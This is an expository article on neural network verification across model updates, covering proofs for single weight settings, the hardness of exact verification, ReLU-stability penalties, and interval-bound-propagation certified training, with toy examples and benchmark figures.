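# Training neural networks so that every new version can be verified

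## Why a new version of a network needs a new proof

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof, rather than testing, to establish how a trained neural network behaves. A proof covers every input in a stated set, even an infinite set such as all the slightly altered copies of a photograph or all the positions from which another aircraft could approach, while a test covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. But a proof holds only for a network with a particular set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and developers change those numbers often. They fine-tune a network on new data, repair it after a mistake, or round its weights so that it runs on a cheaper chip. Each change to the weights makes a new version that the old proof does not cover.

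Proving everything again for each new version is possible in principle but often takes a great deal of computation. Researchers have therefore tried to design training so that each new version is easy to check or needs no new check. The problem is worst for a system that keeps learning after release or modifies itself, because it may produce versions faster than anyone can verify them from scratch.

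### Networks and specifications

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function. Verification research mostly deals with the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write layer i as V_i = ReLU(W_i V_(i−1) + B_i), where V_(i−1) holds the previous layer's values, W_i the weights and B_i the biases. The last layer usually has no ReLU. From here on, "weights" includes the biases. The architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of the layers, normally stays the same from one version to the next.

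A specification states precisely what a network must do on a given set of inputs, in the form "if the input satisfies this condition, the output satisfies that one". Katz and colleagues worked with 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One specification they proved is that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

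For image classifiers, the usual specification is local robustness. The network must give the correct label to every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given image by at most epsilon, the perturbation radius. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes the two scores that the field reports. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which local robustness has been proved, and it can be much lower. One recent network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has a clean accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04% at a radius of 2/255 of the full brightness range.

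### A proof about one version

The smallest useful example is the network f(x) = 2x − 1, which has one input, one weight and one bias. The specification is that the output stays positive for every x between 0.9 and 1.1. Because the weight is positive, the output rises with x, so its minimum on this interval is at x = 0.9, where it equals 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. This is above zero, which proves that the network meets the specification.

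If retraining changes the weight from 2 to 1, the new version is f(x) = x − 1, its minimum on the same interval is −0.1, and the specification is false. The old proof was correct, but it relied on the weight being 2, so it does not apply to the new version. If retraining had changed the weight to 1.5 instead, the minimum would be 0.35 and the specification would still hold, but proving it would also require a new calculation.

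Redoing the proof takes seconds for a network with one weight. For real networks, the more computationally demanding kind of verifier must start from scratch after even a slight modification, which *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) calls a fundamental limitation of existing tools. According to the paper, this is why developers still judge networks mainly by test accuracy. Updates cause the same problem for models that have no proof. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a released language model accumulates benchmark reports, safety reviews and external sign-offs, all of which refer to one exact set of stored weights. An ordinary update changes those weights, so the operator has to redo all of them.

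### What a verifier does

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a network satisfies a specification. It is sound if it never claims to have proved a false specification. A complete verifier is sound and, given enough time, always finds either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier is sound and fast but may fail to prove true specifications. A certificate is the proof itself, or a set of stored bounds that someone else can use to check it.

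Incomplete verifiers compute bounds, and the crudest method computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. For example, g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals the absolute value of x, so its maximum for x between −1 and 1 is 1, and it meets the specification that g stays below 1.5 on that range. The crude method can't prove this because it bounds each ReLU separately. Each can reach 1, so the method gives an upper bound of 2, even though the two neurons are never positive together.

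Branch and bound fixes this by splitting the problem into cases. If x is zero or more, the second neuron outputs 0 and g is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron outputs 0 and g is also at most 1. Both cases pass, and together they cover every value of x. Complete verifiers do the same on a large scale. They compute bounds, split wherever the bounds are too loose, and repeat until they prove every case or find a real counterexample.

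Verification time depends mainly on how many neurons the verifier may have to split into separate on and off cases. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, call a ReLU stable on a given input region if it is always on or always off there. The verifier can replace a stable ReLU with a linear function. A ReLU is unstable if the verifier's bounds allow it to be either on or off, and each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases. In the worst case, n unstable ReLUs produce 2^n cases, which is a 91-digit number when n is 300. Network size alone is therefore a poor predictor of verification time. Xiao and colleagues expect a network of 1,000 ReLUs with 100 unstable ones to be much easier to verify than a network of 200 that are all unstable.

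Tighter bounds can also remove splits. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a four-neuron example in which one neuron's input first seems to range from −0.16 to 0.9. A more careful calculation raises the lower bound to 0, so there is no need to split on that neuron.

### Why exact verification is hard

No cleverness with splits is likely to remove the exponential worst case. Katz and colleagues argued this by turning a standard hard puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each containing three true-or-false variables or their negations, and the question is whether some assignment makes at least one entry true in every clause. Write true as 1 and false as 0. A single ReLU then handles a clause with entries q1, q2 and q3:

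y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

A clause's y value is 1 if any entry is 1, and 0 if none is. The y values of all n clauses add up to n exactly when the assignment satisfies every clause. A few extra ReLUs force the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1. A method that could always decide quickly whether this network's output can reach n could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

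In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and closed gaps in the original proof. To show that the problem belongs to NP, Katz and colleagues had guessed a violating input without showing that such an input can always be written down in reasonable space. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which neurons are on and which are off. Once that pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming finds a suitable input in polynomial time. Verification therefore takes polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

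Finding a violation is NP-complete. Proving that there is none is the complementary problem, which Wurm (2026) lists as co-NP-complete for ReLU networks in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. An input that causes a violation is a short certificate that one exists, but there is no known form of certificate for the absence of violations that is always short. A branch-and-bound proof may have to record every case.

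These are worst cases, and verification is much easier in practice. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It combines branch and bound with fast bounds computed on graphics processors. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, though some of its specifications allowed only one pixel to vary. The largest language model that Liu and colleagues updated has 27 billion parameters, nearly 200 times as many.

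A verifier can also give wrong results even if its method is sound on paper. The organisers recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools, though only one each for two of those eight. One of their longer-term goals is for verifiers to output proofs of the specifications they claim to have established.

The best tools can fail even on networks trained to be easy to certify. One of the competition's benchmarks used six such image classifiers. Out of 60,000 robustness checks on them, 2,994 were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each. Running just those undecided checks one after another would take about 35 days, and the checks would have to be repeated if the six networks were retrained. For one classifier, 14.33% of the checks timed out, so its certified accuracy of 60.28% is only a lower limit. The true share of robust images could be as high as about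 74.6%.

Ugare and colleagues reuse part of the first proof. They save its tree of case splits, prune the splits that helped little, and start verifying the updated network from what remains. In their small example, this cuts the bound calculations from nine to three. The average speedup was 2.4-fold on image classifiers and 3.8-fold on the ACAS Xu networks. These speedups are useful but do little to offset exponential growth, and the verifier still has to compute fresh bounds with the new weights. The method also relies on the two versions being similar. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which reuses old proofs in a different way, notes that many results cannot be inherited after a large enough modification.

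### Four ways to keep versions checkable

If faster verifiers are not enough, developers can instead limit what must be verified. They can shape the weights with a penalty or a training loss, choose an architecture that guarantees the property, confine updates to weights certified in advance, or verify a simpler substitute for the full network.

Training can make a network easier to verify because the difficulty of a proof depends on the network's weights as well as the function they compute. Relusplitter, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, makes stable neurons unstable without changing the function the network computes, and the same specification becomes harder to prove. Training can do the opposite. In the example with weight w and bias −1, a developer could add the term max(0, 1 − 0.9w) to the training loss. The term is 0.1 when w = 1 and vanishes once the lower bound on the output reaches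 zero. Methods for real networks penalise unstable ReLUs or train on a loss computed from interval bounds. They make a successful proof more likely but don't guarantee one, so the verifier still has to run on every version. Kaulen and colleagues also note a drawback of certified training, which minimises a proved or approximate upper bound on the worst-case loss: the resulting networks generally do far worse on clean data than conventionally trained ones.

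A suitable architecture can remove the need to check each version. If 2x − 1 is replaced with f(x) = e^w · x, the output is positive for every positive x, whatever value training gives to w. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) proves a more substantial result of this type. It shows that a certain kind of layer is monotone at every parameter setting that meets two stated assumptions, so no optimiser, loss or dataset can take it outside the certified regime. Verification after training, by contrast, "certifies one parameter setting at a time". Other architectures only make each check faster. Two-level lattice networks, for instance, allow fast special-purpose algorithms, but every version still needs its own run. Fixing the form also limits what a network can compute. Even in the toy case, 2x − 1 is negative when x is between 0 and 0.5, but e^w · x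 cannot be negative for any positive x.

If updates must keep the weights within a fixed region, one proof of the specification can cover every version in that region. With the bias held at −1, the minimum of the toy network is 0.9w − 1, which is positive for every w above 10/9. One proof therefore covers all versions with w between 1.2 and 3. Changing w from 2 to 1.5 needs no new proof, and a system that enforces the region would reject a change from 2 to 1.

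Such regions are harder to certify exactly than single versions. Wurm shows that when the weights can vary, finding a violation is complete for the existential theory of the reals, the class of problems that reduce efficiently to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This class contains NP and is probably larger. The result holds even for networks with no ReLUs and for very small ranges of weights, because an unknown weight multiplies an unknown value from the previous layer. In practice, one would settle for sound but loose bounds.

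Limiting how far the weights can change does not by itself certify the new version. Liu and colleagues confine each update to the interval that rounding discards, so rounding the updated weights reproduces the released file bit for bit. They state that the updated model is still a different function and that the validation of the released model does not transfer to it.

Verifying a substitute means proving something about a smaller component and leaving the large network unproved. The competition's safeNLP benchmark is an example. A language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a classifier with a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs sorts these lists, for example to recognise users asking whether they are talking to a machine. The verifier checks only the classifier, which could then act as a filter in front of a larger system. Developers may retrain that larger system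 without invalidating the filter's certificate. If they retrain the model that produces the 30 numbers, the certificate is still true but may no longer cover the right inputs, since the same sentences can produce different numbers.

All four approaches keep successive versions within a verifiable model class, a set of models that someone can feasibly check against a specification. It is an open question whether a system that keeps changing itself can be kept within such a class, and how much capability it loses by staying there. These questions have to be answered together, because a network that returns 1 for every input satisfies the positivity specification in every version but has no other use.

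## Penalising neurons that make verification slow

Researchers usually train a network first and then try to verify it. In 2018 Xiao and colleagues proposed designing the two steps together to produce a network that is accurate, robust and quick to verify. Other methods have since achieved higher accuracy, but their penalty on unstable ReLUs remains a standard point of comparison.

They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. All their networks started from adversarial training, in which an attack program repeatedly searches for small changes to images that fool the current network, and the network trains on the changed images. This makes a network harder to fool but does not prove that it can't be fooled.

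### What the solver has to do

To get proofs, Xiao and colleagues used a complete verifier by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake. It translates the network and the specification into a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let x be the number entering a ReLU, z the number leaving it, and l and u the lower and upper bounds on x. If the ReLU is unstable, the verifier adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

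z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ x − l·(1 − a)

The constraints force z = x when a = 1, so the neuron is on, and z = 0 when a = 0. The solver may have to try both values of a, which causes the branching. A stable ReLU doesn't need a, because the verifier can write z = x or z = 0 directly.

Sparse weights shrink the program in a different way, by removing a term from a constraint for each weight that is exactly zero. Xiao and colleagues used ℓ1 regularisation, which drives many weights towards zero by adding a small multiple of the sum of their absolute values to the training loss. They then set every weight smaller than 0.001 in magnitude to zero.

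These two ordinary techniques made a large difference on MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.1, a tenth of the brightness range. For a network with adversarial training alone, the verifier could prove robustness for only 19% of images, even with an hour for each. Verification was so slow that this test covered only the first 100 images. With ℓ1 regularisation and weight pruning added, the verifier proved robustness for 89.13% of images with a limit of 120 seconds each. Clean accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 98.99%.

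The smaller program is probably only part of the explanation. ℓ1 regularisation alone also cut the average number of unstable ReLUs per image from 1,518 to 505. Smaller weights give narrower bounds, which are less likely to have zero between them.

Xiao and colleagues then removed ReLUs that had little effect. They replaced a ReLU with zero if it was on for fewer than 10% of the training images, and let its input pass through unchanged if it was off for fewer than 10%. This left 278 unstable ReLUs and raised certified accuracy to 91.58%. They used the resulting network as the control when measuring the effect of their penalty.

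### The penalty

A neuron is stable when its two bounds have the same sign. The product sign(u)·sign(l) records this exactly, as 1 for stable and −1 for unstable, but it is useless for training. Training follows slopes, and this function is flat everywhere except where it jumps. Xiao and colleagues replaced it with a smooth function, which they called RS loss:

F(u, l) = −tanh(1 + u·l)

The function tanh is S-shaped, with values between −1 and 1. For an unstable neuron with bounds u = 2 and l = −1, the product ul is −2 and F = −tanh(−1), about +0.76. For a stable neuron with u = 2 and l = 1, F = −tanh(3), about −0.995. Training minimises the usual loss plus a small multiple of F for every ReLU, so it favours weights that put both bounds on the same side of zero. In the unstable example, F changes twice as fast with l as with u. A training step therefore mainly raises the lower bound, which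 is closer to zero, and moves the neuron towards being always on.

The penalty needs bounds for every neuron at every training step, and the verifier's own method of computing them is too slow for that. Xiao and colleagues instead used interval arithmetic, which needs only matrix multiplications. Its bounds can be too wide but never too narrow, so the penalty reaches every unstable neuron and, unnecessarily, some stable ones. The number of neurons flagged as unstable is therefore an upper limit on the number the verifier will find. In the third layer of one penalised MNIST network, the verifier found 14.7 unstable ReLUs per image on average, while plain interval arithmetic flagged 33.5. A refined version that cancels matching terms between layers flagged 19.0.

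### What the penalty gained and cost

The table compares the control networks with networks trained the same way but with the penalty added. Solve time is the solver's average per image, with a limit of 120 seconds.

| Dataset and radius | Clean accuracy, control → penalty | Certified accuracy, control → penalty | Solve time in seconds, control → penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% → 98.68% | 91.58% → 94.33% | 6.43 → 0.49 |
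| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40% → 98.10% | 86.45% → 89.79% | 9.41 → 1.13 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75% → 97.33% | 77.99% → 80.68% | 11.80 → 2.78 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64% → 61.12% | 45.53% → 45.93% | 21.75 → 13.50 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69% → 40.45% | 7.09% → 20.27% | 82.91 → 22.33 |

On MNIST the solver became 4 to 13 times faster, and clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. A heavier penalty at radius 0.1 made the solver 65 times faster than with no penalty and lowered clean accuracy by one point. On CIFAR-10 the solver became only 1.6 to 3.7 times faster, and clean accuracy fell by 3.5 points at the smaller radius and 10.2 at the larger.

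These speedups leave out the time the verifier spends computing bounds and writing out the program before the solver starts. With that included, the average time per image on MNIST at radius 0.1 falls from 16.0 to 5.5 seconds, and the speedup across the five settings is between 1.3 and 3 times. With all the techniques combined, checking all 10,000 MNIST test images at 5.5 seconds each takes about 15 hours for each new version, whereas it would take more than a year for the network with adversarial training alone.

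On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the share of images verified as robust from 7.09% to 20.27%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the verifier finishing more often within 120 seconds. The control network withstood a strong attack on 31.28% of images, so its true robustness lies between 7.09% and 31.28%. The verifier's counterexamples show that the penalised network is robust on at most 22.74% of images. The penalty therefore removed most of the uncertainty, but it may well have made the network less robust.

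Larger networks were still slow to verify. On MNIST at radius 0.3, a six-layer network trained with the penalty had a certified accuracy of only 59.60%, compared with 80.68% for the three-layer one, because the verifier ran out of time on many more images. On CIFAR-10, methods that trained directly against a proved bound already had higher certified accuracy in 2018, reaching 53.89% at radius 2/255. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs than remain after training with their penalty.

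### Certificates that depend on the training method

Those rival methods also have a weakness, because of how incomplete verifiers treat an unstable ReLU. They use a relaxation instead of branching. A relaxation is a simpler set of constraints that allows every true output and some false ones. For the earlier neuron with bounds −1 and 2, a common linear relaxation allows any output between the ReLU and the straight line joining its end points. At x = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows anything up to 2/3. Such errors build up through the layers, and the final bound may be too loose to prove anything.

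Training can compensate for this by finding weights for which a particular relaxation is tight. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, did so for networks with one hidden layer by optimising the weights and the certificate together. They obtained an MNIST network with a proof that no attack within radius 0.1 could cause more than 35% test error. Xiao and colleagues call this co-training and point out that the resulting certificate can work poorly on networks trained with a different method. When Raghunathan and colleagues applied their certificate to a network trained with Wong and Kolter's method, it could prove robustness for less than 10% of images. Wong and Kolter's certificate did just as badly on the network of Raghunathan and colleagues.

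A complete verifier doesn't depend on the training method in this way. Xiao and colleagues therefore call their techniques universal. Fewer branches and fewer variables should help any complete verifier. Stable neurons should also help incomplete verifiers, because a relaxation adds no error at a stable ReLU.

Better relaxations also reduce the dependence. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), by the same three researchers, introduces one that constrains neurons jointly instead of one at a time. Even on networks trained for a different relaxation, it gave tighter certificates than the relaxation used in training. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) scaled this approach to larger networks in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*. On two networks not trained for verification,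 they raised certified accuracy from 1% to 88% on MNIST and from 6% to 40% on CIFAR-10. The weights did not change, so the 1% was due far more to the weakness of the verifier than to any weakness of the network. Likewise, if a proof fails after an update, the new version may be just as robust as the old one but less suited to the verifier.

### Later tests and newer penalties

The 2018 penalty, RS loss, did less well when another group tested it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, trained MNIST networks for radius 0.3 and checked them with α,β-CROWN at three radii. On a network with about 170,000 parameters, the version trained with RS loss passed 96.9% of the checks at radius 0.1, 71.8% at 0.2 and 3.9% at 0.3. A network with adversarial training and no stability penalty passed 13.3% at 0.3. Xiao and colleagues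 had certified 80.68% at that radius, but their network had a clean accuracy of 97.33%, compared with 99.2% for the retested network. The retest probably regularised the network much less, in which case the two results reflect different balances between clean accuracy and verifiability.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues propose an alternative that computes no bounds during training. It searches for a nearby image that changes the pattern of on and off neurons as much as possible, then penalises the difference. Networks trained with this method alone passed 47.4% of the checks at radius 0.3. When it was added to RS loss, they passed 79.0%, and clean accuracy fell by 2.8 points. However, a network with 1.9 million parameters trained with the new method alone passed none of the checks at radius 0.3 within two minutes per image.

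These penalties also work late in training, which matters for a network that will go through many versions. Liu, Zhao and colleagues added their penalty while fine-tuning ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, and up to 80.1% of the neurons in the largest one were stable. Xiao and colleagues used RS loss on CIFAR-10 only in the last fifth of training. So a developer could include a penalty in each update without starting again from random weights.

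Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, applies the idea to networks that stand in for an expensive calculation so that an optimiser can search for the best input. Finding the lowest output of such a network is closely related to verification, as in the proof that 2x − 1 stays positive. Tsay's stability penalty is the distance the nearer bound would have to move to make the neuron stable:

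min(max(−l, 0), max(u, 0))

Tsay's penalty equals 1 for the bounds (2, −1) and 0 for (2, 1). Its advantage over RS loss is on very unstable neurons. For bounds of 5 and −5, tanh is so flat that the slope of RS loss is practically zero, and training gets almost no signal to stabilise the neuron. Tsay's penalty still has a slope of 1. This matters here because the input region is the function's whole domain rather than a small neighbourhood of one image, so the bounds tend to be wide.

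In one test, networks with 125 ReLUs learned a standard two-input test function. Without a penalty, all 125 were unstable and the solver could not find the minimum in 30 minutes. RS loss left at least 122 unstable on average, and the solver still ran out of time. Tsay's penalty at medium strength left about 54 unstable, and the solver finished in 0.74 seconds. Across three such functions, medium strength raised the squared prediction error of networks of this size by about a third. A weaker setting lowered the error by a fifth and still cut the solve time for the first function to 8 seconds. The penalty made training roughly 1.6 to 3 times slower.

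Tsay also penalised the average width of the bounds. On a problem of choosing which facilities to open, this cut the solve time for the deepest network from 702 seconds to 0.19 and slightly improved its predictions. A third penalty acts directly on the error of the linear relaxation. It almost eliminated that error but left nearly every neuron unstable, so the solver still had to branch and was often slow. It works best combined with the penalty on width.

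Comparisons of verification speed mean little unless the networks are about equally accurate. In the same experiments, the solver finished one facility problem in 0.03 seconds with strong ℓ1 regularisation, but the prediction error had risen tenfold because the network had collapsed into a nearly constant function. Tsay's networks are also very small, with at most 250 hidden neurons.

*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) uses a different formula, which penalises unstable ReLUs according to the ratio u/(u − l). This ratio is the same for u = 2 and l = −1 as for u = 20 and l = −10, so wide bounds alone do not flatten the penalty.

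### Finding stable neurons without retraining

A verifier can also exploit stability in a network not trained for it. Each branch narrows the set of inputs under consideration. Once the verifier has assumed that one neuron is on, another neuron that was unstable over the whole region may always be off for the remaining inputs. VeriStable, a program by Duong and colleagues, looks for such neurons during the search. It picks those with a bound close to zero, since they are the most likely to become stable, and solves small optimisation problems to tighten their bounds.

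They tested it on 51 hard MNIST problems with a limit of 900 seconds each. The verifier they started from solved 4. Adding the search for stable neurons alone raised this to 6, and exploring several branches in parallel alone raised it to 14. The two together solved 38, because each stable neuron removes branches that the parallel search would otherwise have to cover. Restarting stuck searches brought the total to 48. The method doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't reduce accuracy, but tightening the bounds takes up a noticeable share of the verification time.

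## Training on interval bounds

The stability penalty uses interval bounds only to find unstable neurons, and it leaves the proof to a slow verifier that runs after training. Training can instead directly improve the bounds on the network's outputs. The verifier needs these same bounds, so much of the proof is done by the time training ends.

Wong and Kolter took this approach in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017). Their relaxation encloses all the network's possible outputs in a larger convex region, and they trained the network against the worst output in that region. In 2018 Mirman, Gehr and Vechev applied abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that follows sets of possible values instead of single values. They trained networks with several kinds of enclosing shape, the simplest being a box with one interval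 per neuron. Later that year, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that interval bound propagation (IBP), which uses only the box, beat more elaborate shapes in most settings when combined with a careful training schedule.

### Pushing a box through the network

Let m hold the midpoints of the intervals entering a layer and r their radii, meaning half their widths. At the input, m is the image and every entry of r is epsilon. A layer with weights W and biases b turns them into

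new midpoints = Wm + b
new radii = |W|r

where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. The radii can only add up, because in the worst case each input sits at whichever end of its interval does the most harm. For the earlier network 2x − 1 with x between 0.9 and 1.1, the midpoint is 1 and the radius 0.1. The rule gives a new midpoint of 1 and a new radius of 0.2, so the output lies between 0.8 and 1.2. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so it is enough to apply it to both ends of the interval.

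This takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, standard training took Gowal and colleagues 1.5 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training images), and IBP took 3.5 seconds. Adversarial training took 8.5 seconds, and a later, faster version of Wong and Kolter's method took two minutes.

### The verified loss

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. IBP gives an interval for each score. In the worst case, the correct class gets its lower bound and every other class gets its upper bound. If the correct class still has the highest score, the image is provably robust.

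Gowal and colleagues tighten this test by bounding the difference between two scores directly. Suppose the correct class scores 3h and a rival scores 2h, where h is a neuron with values between 1 and 2. If the scores are bounded separately, the correct score could be as low as 3 and the rival's as high as 4, so the proof fails. But the rival's score minus the correct score is 2h − 3h = −h, which is at most −1, so the rival always scores lower.

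The usual training loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, depends only on these differences:

loss = ln(1 + Σ exp(rival score − correct score))

The sum runs over all rival classes. The loss rises with every difference, so putting in the upper bounds gives a number, called the verified loss, that is at least as large as the loss on any permitted image. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) credits this inequality to Wong and Kolter. In the example, the separate bounds give a verified loss of 1.31 and the direct bound gives 0.31. Any image whose verified loss is below ln 2, about 0.69, is certified, because the exponentials then add to less than 1 and every difference must be negative. Adversarial training has no such threshold, because the attack may miss the worst image.

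### Two networks with the same outputs and different bounds

For x between 0.5 and 1.5, the network y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) always outputs 1, because both neurons are on and y = (x + 1) − x. IBP bounds the first neuron between 1.5 and 2.5 and the second between 0.5 and 1.5. It then subtracts the second neuron's highest value from the first's lowest, and the second's lowest from the first's highest, which puts y between 0 and 2. As in the earlier absolute-value example, no single x produces either pair of values. The specification "y is at least 0.5" is true, but IBP cannot prove it because its lower bound is 0. A stability penalty would not help, since both neurons are already stable.

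A second network could have both output weights equal to zero and an output bias of 1. It computes the same function on this range, and its interval is exactly [1, 1], so the proof succeeds immediately.

Training can move gradually from the first network to the second. Suppose the two neurons have output weights a and −a, and the output bias is 1 − a. For x between 0.5 and 1.5 the output is a(x + 1) − ax + 1 − a, which is 1 whatever the value of a. The clean loss on this range therefore doesn't depend on a, so ordinary training doesn't favour any particular value. But when a is positive, the output interval runs from 1 − a to 1 + a. Training with a loss that rewards a higher lower bound reduces a, and the proof succeeds once a is 0.5 or less. Among networks that fit the data about equally well, certified training thus favours those with tight interval bounds. Reducing a can increase the error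 outside this range, however. At x = −2 the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs 1, so the error would increase if the correct output there were 0.

Real networks adapt in the same way. Gowal and colleagues measured the certified accuracy of their trained networks with IBP and with an exact solver, which had ten minutes per image. On MNIST at radius 0.3, IBP certified 91.79% and the solver 91.95%. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the figures were 31.56% and 32.04%. The gap was wider at 2/255, where IBP certified 44.12% and the solver 50.02%. Checking a new version of such a network with IBP takes about as much computation as classifying the test images twice, whereas the exact checks on Xiao and colleagues' penalised MNIST network took about 15 hours.

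But as with other forms of co-training, the networks adapt to the kind of bound used in training. Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network with IBP at radius 0.3, and interval bounds certified 89.32% of images. On the same network, CROWN, a linear relaxation that usually gives much tighter bounds, certified 34.74%, and Wong and Kolter's bound certified 2.23%. This is possible because neither interval bounds nor linear relaxations are tighter in every case. For a ReLU neuron with input bounds of −1 and 2, CROWN's lower bound on the output is the line z = x, which allows values down to −1, whereas the interval lower bound on a ReLU output is never below zero.

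### Why the radius has to grow slowly

Gowal and colleagues minimise a mixture of two losses:

κ × clean loss + (1 − κ) × verified loss

Training starts with a warm-up of ordinary training, with κ at 1 and epsilon at 0. During the ramp-up, epsilon grows steadily to its target while κ falls to 0.5 or 0. Epsilon then stays at its target for the rest of training. On CIFAR-10, the warm-up took 5,000 of the 100,000 training steps and the ramp-up took 50,000. The target is often larger than the epsilon used for testing. For example, the paper's best MNIST network at epsilon 0.3 was trained at 0.4.

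Without the gradual increase in epsilon, none of the MNIST networks learned anything at radius 0.4. The best accuracy was 11.35%, which is exactly the share of test images that show the digit 1, so these networks probably gave the same answer for every image.

The collapse comes from how fast intervals widen in an untrained network. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculated that each layer multiplies the average width by

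(n / 2) × average size of a weight

where n is the number of inputs to each neuron. With Xavier initialisation, a standard way of choosing random starting weights, this factor equals √n / 4. For a layer with 32,768 inputs it is about 45, and the factors of successive layers multiply. The verified loss then depends far more on the width of the bounds than on whether the network recognises the digit. A network with a constant output has bounds of zero width, so moving towards one is an easy way to reduce the loss. At epsilon = 0, by contrast, the bounds are exact and the verified loss equals the clean loss. The network can learn to classify first and then adjust its weights as the intervals widen.

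Keeping some clean loss until the end of training also protects clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with IBP at 8/255, lowering κ to 0.5 instead of 0 raised clean accuracy from 41.57% to 50.99% but reduced certified accuracy from 29.19% to 27.32%.

### Tighter bounds at the start: CROWN-IBP

Even with a schedule, Zhang and colleagues found that training on IBP alone often diverged. Their method, CROWN-IBP, supplies tighter bounds early in training. It first pushes intervals forward to get bounds for every hidden neuron. It then works backwards from the difference between two scores, replacing each unstable ReLU with a linear bound and each stable one with its exact linear form. This produces a single linear expression in the input, and the method applies the input limits only at that point. In the toy network, the backward pass gives y = (x + 1) − x, so the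 two x terms cancel and the bound is exactly 1.

Full CROWN repeats this backward pass for every hidden neuron, which is too slow for training large networks. CROWN-IBP does it only for the output, so the extra computation grows with the number of classes instead of the number of neurons. The verified loss averages the two bounds, with weight β on the CROWN-IBP bound and 1 − β on the plain interval bound. An average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the loss remains sound. During the ramp-up, β usually falls from 1 to 0, so training ends on plain interval bounds. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout.

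### Shorter training schedules

Gowal and colleagues used a schedule of 3,200 epochs on CIFAR-10, and a later, faster version of CROWN-IBP still needed 2,000. If developers update a network often, training for this long could take more computation than it saves on proofs.

Shi and colleagues reduced the number of training epochs to 160 by dealing with the exploding bounds directly. They draw each starting weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. This makes the average size of a weight 2/n and the widening factor exactly 1. During the ramp-up, they also penalize any layer whose average interval grows too wide compared with the input interval.

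Shi and colleagues also found that IBP training tends to switch neurons off, because a ReLU that is always off outputs exactly zero and its interval therefore has no width. A network with too many of these dead neurons loses capacity. To counter this, they add another penalty that balances neurons that are always on against those that are always off. They also add batch normalisation to every layer, which rescales each neuron's values and centres them near zero.

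On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, normalising every layer raised average certified accuracy from 30.57% to 32.99%. Adding the new starting weights and the two penalties raised it to 34.42%. Without the penalties, the starting weights lowered certified accuracy slightly. Training took about 2.6 hours on one GPU, compared with about 58 GPU-hours for the faster version of CROWN-IBP.

The table shows the best results from these years, with clean accuracy in brackets.

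| Method | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability penalty, Xiao and colleagues, 2018 | 80.68% (97.33%) | 45.93% (61.12%) | 20.27% (40.45%) |
| IBP, Gowal and colleagues, 2018 | 91.95% (98.34%) | 50.02% (70.16%) | 32.04% (49.49%) |
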